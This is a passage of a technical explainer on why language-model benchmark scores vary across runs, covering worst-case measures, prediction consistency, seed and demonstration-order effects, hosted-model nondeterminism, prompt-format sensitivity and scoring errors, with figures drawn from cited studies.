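Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean has a similar flaw. For A it gives 71.4%, but A has no runs near that score. A normal distribution with A's mean and standard deviation would produce a run of 52% or less only about once in 400 runs, but A had one in ten runs.

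With ten runs or fewer, the mean minus three standard deviations is lower than every observed score, unless all the scores are equal. It therefore cannot help a reader find out whether a run failed. If one run lies $d$ below the mean, the other $n-1$ deviations must add up to $d$, so their squares add up to at least $d^2/(n-1)$. This means $d$ can be at most $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ sample standard deviations, which is 2.85 for ten runs and less for fewer.

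### The worst run and the worst answer to each question

All the measures so far treat a run as a single score. A researcher can instead average the worst result on each test question, which often gives a much lower number. Suppose a model answers four questions under three prompts and gets one question wrong under each prompt, a different one each time. Its accuracy is 75% under every prompt, but the average of the worst results is 25%, because it answers only one question correctly under all three.

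| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | wrong | right | right | right | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | right | wrong | right | right | 75% |
| Prompt 3 | right | right | wrong | right | 75% |
| Right under all three | no | no | no | yes | 25% |

Let $z_j(c)$ be 1 if the model gets question $j$ right under configuration $c$, and 0 otherwise. The two worst cases take the minimum at different points:

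$$\text{worst run} = \min_c \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j(c), \qquad \text{worst per question} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_c z_j(c).$$

In this example, the worst prompt scores 75%, while worst-case accuracy per question is 25%. The per-question figure can never be higher than the worst prompt's score, because a question answered correctly under every prompt is also answered correctly under the worst one. Best-case accuracy per question is 100%, because every question has at least one prompt that works. The gap between best-case and worst-case accuracy per question is therefore 75 points, even though the spread between prompts is zero.

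The per-question figure can't be calculated from the run scores alone. B's ten runs could have failed on largely the same reviews, leaving 77% right in every run, or each of the 200 reviews could have been wrong in at least one run, making the figure zero. Adding prompts lowers the figure quickly. If eleven prompts each scored 90% with independent errors, only 31% of questions would be answered correctly under all eleven.

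Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, built RobustAlpacaEval, a benchmark for measuring the per-question worst case. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each user request in a small, varied set, then checked and corrected the paraphrases by hand, giving eleven phrasings per request including the original. The requests have no single correct answer, so the benchmark uses win rate instead of accuracy. A GPT-4 Turbo evaluator compares the tested model's response with one from GPT-4 Turbo itself and estimates the probability that the tested model's is better. A win rate of 50% means the two are equally good.

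For each request, Cao and colleagues took the lowest and highest win rates over the eleven phrasings, then averaged each over all requests. For Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model from Meta, the lowest rates averaged 9.38% and the highest averaged 54.86%, a gap of 45.48 points. The average over all phrasings was 29.18%. Google's Gemma-1.1-7b had a wider gap, 53.65 points, though its average over all phrasings was slightly higher, at 31.04%.

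The 9.38% is the score when every request uses the worst of its eleven phrasings. A user who picked a phrasing at random each time would average about 29%. Each request has its own paraphrases, so the 9.38% is not the score of any one way of writing prompts, and there is no worst run in the sense of the ten-run table.

Chance alone can also produce a large gap. If wording had no effect and each response won outright with a probability of 29%, at least one of the eleven responses would still win for 98% of requests, and at least one would lose for practically all of them. The evaluator in RobustAlpacaEval gives probabilities instead of outright wins and losses, which reduces this effect, but the gap still partly measures how much the responses and the evaluator's judgements vary for reasons other than wording. Repeating the same phrasing eleven times would provide a baseline for that variation.

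If some phrasings were bad for every model, users could learn to avoid them. Cao and colleagues checked how often the models in a group had the same worst phrasing. They also calculated Kendall's $W$, which measures how closely several rankings agree on a scale from 0 to 1. Both figures depend on the number of models in the group. If $k$ models rank eleven phrasings at random, they all have the same worst phrasing with probability $(1/11)^{k-1}$, and $W$ averages $1/k$.

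| Models | Same worst phrasing | Expected by chance | Kendall's $W$ | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama-2 models | 2% | 0.8% | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Two Gemma-1.1 models | 13% | 9.1% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| All seven | almost 0% | almost 0% | 0.24 | 0.14 |

The models agree only slightly more than they would by chance. The higher figures for Gemma come mostly from comparing two models instead of three.

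Having access to the model helped little. When Cao and colleagues gave Llama-2-70B-chat its own best and worst phrasings and asked which would lead to the better response, it chose correctly 58.9% of the time, and the other three models did no better than chance. One remedy that worked for Llama-2-70B-chat was to average its next-word probabilities over all eleven phrasings at every step of writing a response. All phrasings then lead to the same response, so the worst and best scores are both 31.36%. But this takes several times as much computation, and it gave the smaller Llama-2-13b-chat 17.26%, well below that model's usual average of 23.97%.

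### Prediction consistency

The per-question worst case falls as a researcher adds configurations. A measure without this drawback is prediction consistency, the share of test questions on which two runs give the same answer:

$$\mathrm{CON}(c, c') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_j(c) = \hat{y}_j(c')\right].$$

Consistency is the share of examples on which two runs give the same answer. With more than two runs, it is usually averaged over all pairs. If two film-review classifiers each get 168 of 200 reviews right, their consistency can be anywhere from 68% to 100%, and would be about 73% if their mistakes were independent.

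In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) measured consistency for RoBERTa-large on 13 language tasks. They fine-tuned the model on each task with five seeds and averaged consistency over the ten possible pairs of runs. They used the full training sets, which ranged from 250 to more than 360,000 examples, so the exact figures don't carry over to sixteen reviews.

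On one version of RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 84.04% with a standard deviation of only 0.47 points. Consistency was 92.78%, so two runs with nearly the same accuracy still disagreed on about 7% of the questions. Consistency reached 98.1% on the film-review task SST-2. It was lowest, at 67.6%, on COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event and has 400 training examples.

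Zhou and colleagues also report correct consistency, the share of questions that both runs get right. In a two-way task, exactly one run is right whenever two runs disagree, so the average accuracy of a pair equals its correct consistency plus half the share of disagreements. For RTE this gives $80.43 + 7.22/2 = 84.04$, which matches the reported accuracy.

The figures for MRPC, a paraphrase task, fail the same check. An accuracy of 90.34% and a consistency of 92.21% imply a correct consistency of about 86%, but the published figure is 52.33%. Zhou and colleagues cite that figure as evidence that consistent predictions are not always correct, but it is probably an error. On CB, a three-way task, an accuracy of 98.8% allows disagreement on at most 2.4% of questions, so consistency should be at least 97.6%, but the reported figure is 91.61%.

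Their measure of variation in accuracy is a good example of why a paper should print its formula. They call it variance and write it as VAR, but define it as

$$\mathrm{VAR} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\left(\zeta_i - \bar{\zeta}\right)^2},$$

where $\zeta_i$ is the score with seed $i$ and $S$ is the number of seeds. The square root makes this a standard deviation, and the divisor is $S$ instead of $S - 1$. On a second version of RTE, VAR is 18.22. Someone who took this for a variance would work out a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The actual standard deviation is 18.2 points with Zhou and colleagues' divisor and 20.4 with the more common one.

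As with method A, the standard deviation doesn't show whether some runs failed outright. A mean of 69.6% with this standard deviation could come from three seeds near 85% and two near 47%, or from five scores spaced evenly from 44% to 95%.

### Random draws and deliberate searches

All the minima in the ten-run table come from random draws. Searching for configurations that make the model do badly usually gives a far lower minimum. On miniImageNet, a standard set of photographs, Fu and colleagues found that the worst of 500 random draws had an accuracy between 24% and 39%, depending on the method. Agarwal and colleagues searched the same collection for training images that lowered accuracy, and got between 4% and 6% for all six methods they tested. Both studies used one labelled photograph for each of five classes. They tested different methods, but most of the gap is probably due to how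 they found the minimum.

Random draws miss the worst training sets because there are so many possible sets. A developer who picks eight positive and eight negative reviews from a pool of 1,000 of each has more than $10^{38}$ sets to choose from. Five hundred random draws give some information about how often bad sets occur but almost none about the single worst set.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate their search with a task whose five classes include snails and red peppers. With a random photograph for each class, the method scored 73.5%. Replacing the snail photograph with the most harmful candidate lowered accuracy to 53.8%, and doing the same for the red pepper photograph lowered it to 37%. After one pass through all the classes, accuracy was 2.9%. The search changes one photograph at a time, so it can miss combinations that give even lower accuracy.

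They argue that these photographs are not errors in the data. Nearly all had correct labels and looked typical of their class, so someone checking them would have had trouble spotting the problem. In one search, 3,335 of the 3,991 sets the algorithm tried (84%) scored below 50%. Many different sets therefore do harm, but the 84% doesn't measure how often sets fail in general, because the algorithm is designed to move towards bad ones.

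Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) applied a related idea to language models in *A Challenging Benchmark for Low-Resource Learning*, and later published the benchmark as *Achilles-Bench*. To select hard training examples for a task, they trained the language model BERT for one pass over the full training data, then measured its loss on each example, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. They kept the examples with the highest loss for each label, with the same number for each label, as in a fair random draw. They also used a human check to try to exclude mislabelled examples.

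The table gives accuracy on film reviews and the average over eight language tasks, with 16 training examples per label. BERT and RoBERTa were fine-tuned, and BLOOM-7.5B used in-context learning.

| Model | Film reviews, random set | Film reviews, hard set | Eight tasks, random set | Eight tasks, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 68.4 | 50.3 | 58.5 | 51.4 |
| RoBERTa | 76.7 | 50.3 | 62.6 | 48.5 |
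| BLOOM-7.5B | 50.5 | 50.1 | 51.2 | 50.0 |

With hard examples, both fine-tuned models fell to chance accuracy on film reviews. BLOOM's accuracy barely changed, but it was already at chance with random examples, so these figures can't show whether hard examples hurt in-context learning less than fine-tuning.

More data did not remove the problem. With 500 examples per label, RoBERTa scored 91.5% on film reviews after training on random sets and 50.6% after training on the hard set. On QQP, the duplicate-question task, it fell from 80.9% to 31.7%. This is well below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the selected examples go against the usual pattern and the model learned the reverse.

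Wang and colleagues also checked whether random sampling would have found such sets. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the worst of 100 random draws scored well above the selected set. But those draws had 500 photographs per class, and draws of that size vary little. Random draws of sixteen reviews vary much more, so the worst of 100 would come closer to what a search finds.

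A searched minimum is the right measure for a developer who lets strangers supply the training examples, since a stranger might deliberately choose harmful ones. It also tests any claim that a method works with every valid training set, because a single counterexample refutes that claim. But it does not show how often randomly drawn training sets fail.

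## What makes accuracy change from one run to the next?

The ten-run table does not show why method A failed in run 9. The developer drew sixteen new reviews for every run, so the reviews and their order changed together, and either could have caused the failure. The developer could separate the two by rerunning method A with run 9's reviews in different orders. If accuracy recovers in most of them, the original order caused the failure, but if it stays near 52%, the reviews themselves did.

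In their survey, Pecher and colleagues use the term "randomness factors" for choices like these, which are left to chance when a researcher trains or prompts a model. Some factors determine which examples the model gets. Others act during fine-tuning, and a few change the answers even when the model and the prompt stay the same.

### Which examples the model sees, and in what order

Before the developer has sixteen labelled reviews, someone has to choose which reviews to label, perhaps from thousands. A data split then divides the labelled reviews into training, validation and test sets. In-context learning also requires choosing which training reviews to use as demonstrations. Each of these steps can change which examples the model learns from. A different split also changes the test reviews, so accuracy can change even if the model behaves exactly as before.

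In an early study, *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) drew ten sets of four film reviews to use as demonstrations and tested a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with each set in all 24 possible orders. Reordering the same four reviews could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

"Calibrate Before Use" traces much of the variation in GPT-3's few-shot accuracy to two biases: the model over-predicts labels that occur often in the prompt and labels that occur near its end. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, GPT-3 called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative. Half of those reviews were positive, so its accuracy couldn't exceed about 60%. A third bias is towards words that are common in GPT-3's training text. In a topic task, it predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist". This bias depends on the label words, so it matters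 less for differences between runs that use the same ones.

The biases mostly shift the model's probabilities in one direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave too many reviews a "positive" probability above 50%, but raising the cut-off to 68% brought accuracy to 94%. Zhao and colleagues estimated such shifts without any labels by putting "N/A" where the test review should go. An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but for one prompt GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. To correct for this, they divided each label's probability for a review by the same label's probability for "N/A", so a review counts as positive only if its "positive" probability is above 61.8%. This correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points.

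But a shift can't explain all of the variation. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) also tested all 24 orders of four reviews. Accuracy was over 85% with some orders and about 50% with others. With most of the failing prompts, the model predicted one label far more often than the other, as the biases would suggest. But when they applied the same kind of correction to GPT-2, accuracy rose and still varied a lot between orders.

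They also found no order that suited every model. One order scored 88.7% on a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights and 51.6% on the next size down. The rankings of the 24 orders on GPT-3's 2.7-billion and 175-billion-weight versions had a correlation of only 0.05. On film reviews, the standard deviation of accuracy was 10.7 points for the smaller version and 0.6 for the larger. On a task of telling subjective from objective sentences, the larger version still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

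More recent models seem to vary less. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights, plus OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, on classification, mathematics and knowledge questions. For each task, it tried ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders. Changing the set gave an average standard deviation of 2.25 points, and changing the order gave 1.97. For GPT-5-nano, the order mattered slightly more than the set (2.34 against 1.98).

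Their design probably understates the effect of a new random draw. In the classification tasks, they sorted each set by label before shuffling it, so if every set has the same number of examples per class, the same shuffle always produces the same sequence of labels. The bias towards the last label then counts only as an effect of order. In an ordinary draw, such as those in the ten-run table, choosing new reviews usually changes the sequence of labels too.

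### New weights and the order of training

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times on four tasks, changing only two random seeds within each task. One seed set the starting values of the new output layer, which has 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights. The other set the order of the training examples. They ran every combination of 25 seeds of each kind on each of the three smaller tasks (625 runs per task) and 15 of each kind on film reviews (225 runs).

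The new layer has few weights, but their starting values can matter because training passes the layer's errors back through the whole model. Different starting values produce different errors, which lead to different changes in the older weights too. The order of the examples matters because training adjusts the weights after each batch, a small group of examples, and each adjustment starts from where the previous one ended. Dodge and colleagues used batches of 16, so with only 16 reviews, one batch would hold them all and the order would have almost no effect.

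On RTE, a task with 2,500 training examples, the standard deviation of accuracy was 6.9 points when both seeds varied. With one seed fixed, it was still 6.6 or 6.7 points, depending on which one. On film reviews, with 67,000 training examples, the standard deviation was 0.28 points when both seeds varied.

The variance of all RTE runs equals the average variance among runs that share a seed, plus the variance between the averages for different seeds. Since $6.6^2/6.9^2$ is about 0.91, one seed alone accounts for at most roughly a tenth of the variance. Most of the rest comes from the particular combination of the two seeds. A developer who finds a good seed for the new weights and keeps it will therefore still see nearly the full variation when the order changes.

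Dodge and colleagues nevertheless report that some seeds are better than others, because the best and worst seeds differed significantly on every task. This test is weaker than it sounds, since they picked those seeds after seeing the results. Twenty-five seeds make 300 pairs, so chance alone would give the most extreme pair a p-value of roughly 0.0032, which is what they found for training order on RTE. The p-value for starting weights on MRPC, 0.000002, is much harder to attribute to chance. One starting-weight seed also ranked among the top three on all four tasks.

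Some runs on the three smaller tasks ended with accuracy close to that of the majority classifier. Mosbach and colleagues found that in such failed runs of BERT, the training loss hardly moved from the value for random guessing, so the model had not learned even its training examples. The gradients, which determine how the algorithm adjusts each weight, had shrunk almost to zero in the lower layers. At the end of training they were nearly a hundred times smaller than in a successful run.

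Large steps early in training help to cause this. The usual training algorithm, Adam, includes a correction that multiplies the step size $\alpha$ at step $t$ by a factor below one:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}.$$

With the common values $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, Adam's bias-correction factor is 0.32 at the first step, 0.15 at the tenth and 0.80 at the thousandth. The original recipe for fine-tuning BERT omitted the correction, which made the earliest steps about three to seven times larger.

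Mosbach and colleagues restored Adam's bias correction and trained for 20 passes instead of three. Over 25 seeds, the standard deviation on the grammar task CoLA fell from 25.6 to 1.8. On RTE it fell from 4.5 to 2.7, and mean accuracy rose from 50.9% to 67.3%. The earlier RTE mean was below the 53% scored by always predicting the most common label, so the standard deviation of 4.5 looks modest partly because so many runs had failed in the same way.

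Many researchers had blamed small training sets for these failures. Mosbach and colleagues tested this by cutting three tasks to 1,000 examples each. Many more runs failed when they trained for three passes, but only one of the 75 runs did when they trained for as many steps as on the full data. The number of steps therefore mattered more than the number of examples, at least down to 1,000, which is still far more than sixteen. Longer training did not remove all the variation, since successful runs with almost the same training loss still differed noticeably on new examples.

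### Identical prompts with different answers

Suppose the developer now fixes the model, the demonstrations and their order. Accuracy can still change if the model writes its answers by sampling, which means drawing each token at random according to its probability. If the model answers question $j$ correctly with probability $p_j$, and draws each answer independently, the standard deviation of accuracy over repeated runs is

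$$\frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j(1-p_j)}.$$

Sampling the model's answers makes accuracy vary between runs, even when the prompt stays the same. With 200 reviews and a 0.84 probability of answering each correctly, the standard deviation of accuracy is 2.6 points. It falls to 1.1 points if the model always gives the same answer on 180 reviews and is equally likely to be right or wrong on the other 20. An evaluator can avoid this source of variation by comparing the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" instead of sampling an answer.

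Another way to avoid sampling is to set the temperature, which controls how random the draws are, to zero. The model then always takes the most probable token, so identical calls should give identical answers. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, using five models that companies host online, including GPT-4o. In February 2025, they sent the same questions ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed, and accuracy differed by up to 15 points between the best and worst runs.

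The size of the effect depended heavily on the task. With demonstrations in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same final answer all ten times on 99.6% of questions about following directions, but on only half of the college mathematics questions. Longer answers tended to be less stable. Atil and colleagues also report a 72-point gap for Mixtral, between a best-case accuracy of 75% and a worst-case accuracy of 3%. These figures take the best or worst answer to each question across all runs, so the gap is not a difference between two runs.

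One of the models, Llama-3-8B, gave identical results every time it was run on a local machine without any optimisations for speed. The differences therefore seem to come from how companies serve the models. The underlying reason is rounding, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, has no numbers between 1 and about 1.0078. If a computer adds 0.0016 to 1, it rounds the result back to 1, and adding 0.0027 afterwards still gives 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets about 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to about 1.0078.

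A hosting company processes requests from many users together, and the number of requests can change how the software groups its additions. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from Thinking Machines that this changing load is the primary reason hosted models give varying answers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a fixed seed can't prevent this variation, because the seed controls only the sampling.

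Rounding differences are tiny, so they change the chosen word only when two candidates are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led with 46.65% to 46.64% for "know". Everything the model writes after that word can then differ, which makes long chains of reasoning especially vulnerable.

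Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the accuracy of a small reasoning model from DeepSeek had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in BF16 and zero with 32-bit numbers. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers shift the score a lot. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Two models that don't write out long reasoning had standard deviations below two points on AIME'24.

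*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the model's probabilities and found that they vary most from run to run when they are between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. When the model samples its answers, this variation can change the text even if the most likely words are not nearly tied. For the film reviews, the evaluator compares two label words, so the predicted label could change only where their probabilities are almost equal.

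### Separating one source from another

The obvious way to measure one factor is to vary it and keep everything else fixed. But the result can depend on where the researcher happened to fix everything else. Suppose the developer tries three sets of reviews in three orders and gets these invented accuracies:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 78 | 84 | 90 | 84 | 6 |
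| Set 2 | 79 | 80 | 81 | 80 | 1 |
| Set 3 | 74 | 76 | 78 | 76 | 2 |

A developer who tried only set 1 would conclude that order contributes 6 points, more than the standard deviation of all nine runs (4.7). With only set 2, the estimate would be 1 point. The average over the three sets is 3 points.

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, turned this averaging into a general method:

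1. Vary the factor of interest over $N$ settings, with all other factors fixed, and calculate the mean and standard deviation of the $N$ scores.
2. Repeat this under $M$ different settings of the other factors.
3. Average the $M$ standard deviations. This is the contributed standard deviation, $s_c$, and measures the factor of interest.
4. Take the standard deviation of the $M$ means. This is the mitigated standard deviation, $s_m$, and measures the other factors together.
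5. Vary everything at once in a separate set of $N \times M$ runs to get the overall standard deviation, $s_o$.

The importance of the factor is then

$$\text{importance} = \frac{s_c - s_m}{s_o}.$$

In the invented table, $s_c$ is 3, $s_m$ is 4 and the nine runs can stand in for the separate set, so the importance of order is $(3-4)/4.7$, or about −0.2. Pecher and colleagues call a factor important if its score is above zero, meaning it contributes more than all the other factors together. This standard is demanding, so a factor that misses it can still have a real effect.

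The main example is Flan-T5, a small language model from Google, tested on film reviews with two demonstrations per class and scored by macro F1 instead of accuracy. When the other factors were fixed at a single setting, the order of the demonstrations seemed to contribute 3.01 points, more than the overall standard deviation of 2.24. After averaging over many settings of the other factors, order contributed 0.87 and the other factors 1.93. The importance of order is therefore $(0.87-1.93)/2.24$, or −0.47.

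Fixing the other factors at a single setting can also make an effect look too small. On the same task, the choice of demonstrations seemed to contribute 0.41 points for the 2023 model Zephyr-7B at one setting, but the average across settings was 0.74 points.

The table compares Flan-T5, which learned from its prompt, with BERT, which Pecher and colleagues fine-tuned. Both worked on film reviews.

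| Factor | Flan-T5: contributed | Flan-T5: importance | BERT: contributed | BERT: importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which reviews have labels | 2.17 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Data split | 2.13 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Which reviews become demonstrations | 2.12 | 0.57 | – | – |
| Order | 0.87 | −0.47 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Starting values of new weights | – | – | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| All factors together | 2.24 | – | 0.97 | – |

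The importance scores in the table are not shares of a total, so several factors can each score higher than all the rest combined. For Flan-T5, the first three factors probably have the same effect, because a new set of labelled reviews or a new split also puts different reviews into the prompt, and the three contributions are almost equal. For BERT, changing any single factor reproduces most of the overall variation, as Dodge and colleagues found with their two seeds. Holding one factor fixed would therefore make BERT's results only slightly steadier.

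Across seven classification tasks and four models, the choice of demonstrations mattered most for in-context learning, with an average importance of 0.25. The order of the demonstrations had an average importance of −0.28 on tasks with two classes and 0.16 on tasks with more. For fine-tuning, the data split (0.52) and the choice of labelled examples (0.34) mattered most. Training order and starting weights were important on most two-class tasks, but usually not on the others.

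With more classes, order thus mattered more for one method and less for the other. Between film reviews and a topic task with 14 classes, its importance rose from −0.53 to 0.41 for Llama-2, which learned from its prompt, and fell from 0.45 to −0.55 for BERT. More classes also meant more demonstrations, but adding demonstrations per class had no consistent effect on the importance of order, so the number of demonstrations probably doesn't explain the rise. The tasks also differ in subject and difficulty, which could explain some of the rise.

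This helps reconcile Pecher and colleagues' results with those of Li and colleagues, who found that order matters about as much as the choice of examples. All of Li and colleagues' classification tasks have at least four classes. Both groups used the 14-class topic task. On that task, Pecher and colleagues also found that order and choice contributed similarly for Mistral-7B (1.88 and 1.89 points) and Zephyr (0.59 and 0.58), while order contributed more than choice for Llama-2.

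Using more demonstrations did make it less important which ones were selected. For Zephyr on film reviews, the score fell from 0.39 with two per class to 0.02 with ten. The prompt format mattered too. Pecher and colleagues mostly used a format that states the task and lists the possible labels. When they switched to minimal formats, with just the text and a word or two before the label, the order of the demonstrations became important in many more cases, especially for Flan-T5. Zhao and colleagues and Lu and colleagues used similarly bare formats, which may be one reason they saw such large effects of order.

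Pecher and colleagues tested only models from 2023 or earlier, with at most 13 billion weights, and compressed the three largest to save computation. Some models also did poorly on the tasks. Zephyr averaged 60% on film reviews, against 87% for BERT, and the larger models often answered "neutral", which counted as wrong. Part of the variation may therefore reflect how often a model gave an allowed label rather than how well it classified the reviews.

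For fine-tuning, the researchers trained on 800 of their 1,000 labelled examples, so the BERT figures do not show what happens with sixteen examples. The importance scores also depend on the size of the study. When Pecher and colleagues cut the number of settings of the other factors from 100 to 10 and the test set to 500 examples, the importance of choosing which reviews to label fell from 0.56 to zero for Flan-T5. The factor's own contribution hardly changed, but the estimate for the other factors more than doubled.

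## Do recent models still vary with the wording and layout of the prompt?

They do, but the accuracy of large models from 2025 usually shifts by only a few points when the layout changes. The accuracy of small models can shift by tens of points, though part of that shift comes from scoring software that fails to recognise correct answers.

A change in prompt format can be as small as writing "REVIEW - " instead of "Review: " before each film review, or adding a blank line before the label.

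### Punctuation and spacing in 2023

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, showed how much such details could matter. They took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and wrote rules that generate equivalent formats for each one. The rules could change:

- the capitals in field names such as "Passage" and "Answer"
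- the separator after a field name, such as a colon, a dash or a line break
- the spacing between fields
- the numbering of answer options (A, B, C or I, II, III) and the brackets around it

The field names themselves, the demonstrations and their order stayed fixed, so the meaning did too.

For LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model from Meta, accuracy differed by up to 76 points between equivalent prompt formats. In a task of sorting passages into four types of stereotype, just removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Jumps that large were unusual. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and 11% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by five points or more.

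Ten formats are a small sample, so Sclar and colleagues also searched among 320 per task. Testing every format on 1,000 examples would take 320,000 answers, and they allowed 40,000. They used Thompson sampling, a method that spends most of its tests on the most promising candidates. If a format has produced $S$ correct answers out of $N$, the algorithm draws a plausible accuracy for it from the distribution

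$$\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha + S,\ \beta + N - S),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ express the starting assumptions. This distribution narrows as $N$ grows. The algorithm tests the format with the highest draw on a few new examples, updates $S$ and $N$, and repeats. Halfway through the budget, it starts looking for the lowest accuracy instead.

With this search, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The largest spreads were 87.6 and 56.2 points, respectively. These medians are not comparable with the earlier 7.5, because searching more formats finds formats with more extreme results.

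Unreadable answers can't explain most of these results, because for every model except GPT-3.5, Sclar and colleagues compared the probabilities of the valid options, which always produces a valid answer. When they let the models write their own answers and checked whether the text began with the right one, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Accuracy then correlated with how often the model gave any valid option (0.64 to 0.96).

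### Correct answers that the scorer misses

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. For example, if the correct answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", a common scoring rule that counts matching words gives it half marks. If another prompt leads the model to write "50 years", the same answer gets full marks.

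Comparing option probabilities can fail too. One of Hua and colleagues' templates tells the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A model following this instruction would start its reply with "I", so the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first word may be a poor indicator of which option it would choose.

They tested seven models, from 7-billion-parameter open models to GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks. Each benchmark had 12 prompt templates with different instructions, option labels and requests for an answer. They scored the answers with the usual rules and then with a model judge. They gave the judge, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and used it to check whether the two answers matched.

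On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues also report a judged range of 17 points, which must be an error, since twelve scores that far apart have a standard deviation of at least 3.5. A range of 1.7 would fit.)

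Using the judge reduced the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised its mean accuracy from 37% to 56%, so newer models alone don't account for the improvement. This doesn't overturn Sclar and colleagues' results, because their prompts contained demonstrations in which the answer came directly after "Answer:", which made the most probable option a more natural measure of the model's answer.

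A judge isn't always necessary. On the MATH benchmark, the ordinary scorer recognises equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's.

Average accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. Three students checked 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, only 52% had the same correctness under every template. Across all six benchmarks, the figure was 73%. Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact, which is reasonable for average accuracy but not for a user who needs the same answer each time.

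The templates preserve the meaning, with some exceptions. For example, one asks which answer the model "prefers", which is a slightly different question. On MATH, the demonstrations changed along with the template, so those results don't isolate the effect of wording.

Judges can also add variation of their own. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own answers on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation was 2.0 points, but it was 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. Judges also depend on their own prompts:

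- *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared three prompts for judges that assess text on five criteria. The mean scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 moved by less than one point, but on single criteria the best and worst prompts for a given judge and language differed by 5.5 to 9.6 points on average.
- *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that minor wording changes can shift a judge's alignment score by 1 to 5 points.
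- *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) put ten questions to two judges 20 times each, and switching between two equivalent prompts changed several majority verdicts.

Comparing an answer with a known correct one is probably an easier job, so Hua and colleagues' judge should be steadier than these.

### A scorer that reads only the first letter

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, give the clearest example of a scoring error that looks like a model failure. They asked five small models to think step by step before answering ARC-Challenge questions. The scorer checked for the chosen letter at the start of the response, where the models had usually written a word such as "The" or "Let", so all five scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

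Karmakar and Chatterjee then rescored the same responses in two ways. In one, they searched the text for phrases such as "the correct answer is". In the other, they added "Final answer:" to the end of each response and made the model complete it with one of the four letters.

| Model | Four other prompts, average | Step by step, original scorer | Step by step, phrase search | Step by step, forced letter |
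|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1 | 9.8 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2 | 18.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.5 | 19.8 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.3 | 12.8 | 74.8 | 76.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.7 | 10.4 | 71.0 | 89.6 |

The drop almost disappears. The phrase search works less well for Qwen-2.5-7B because the model sometimes repeated letters or ran out of space, which caused search errors.

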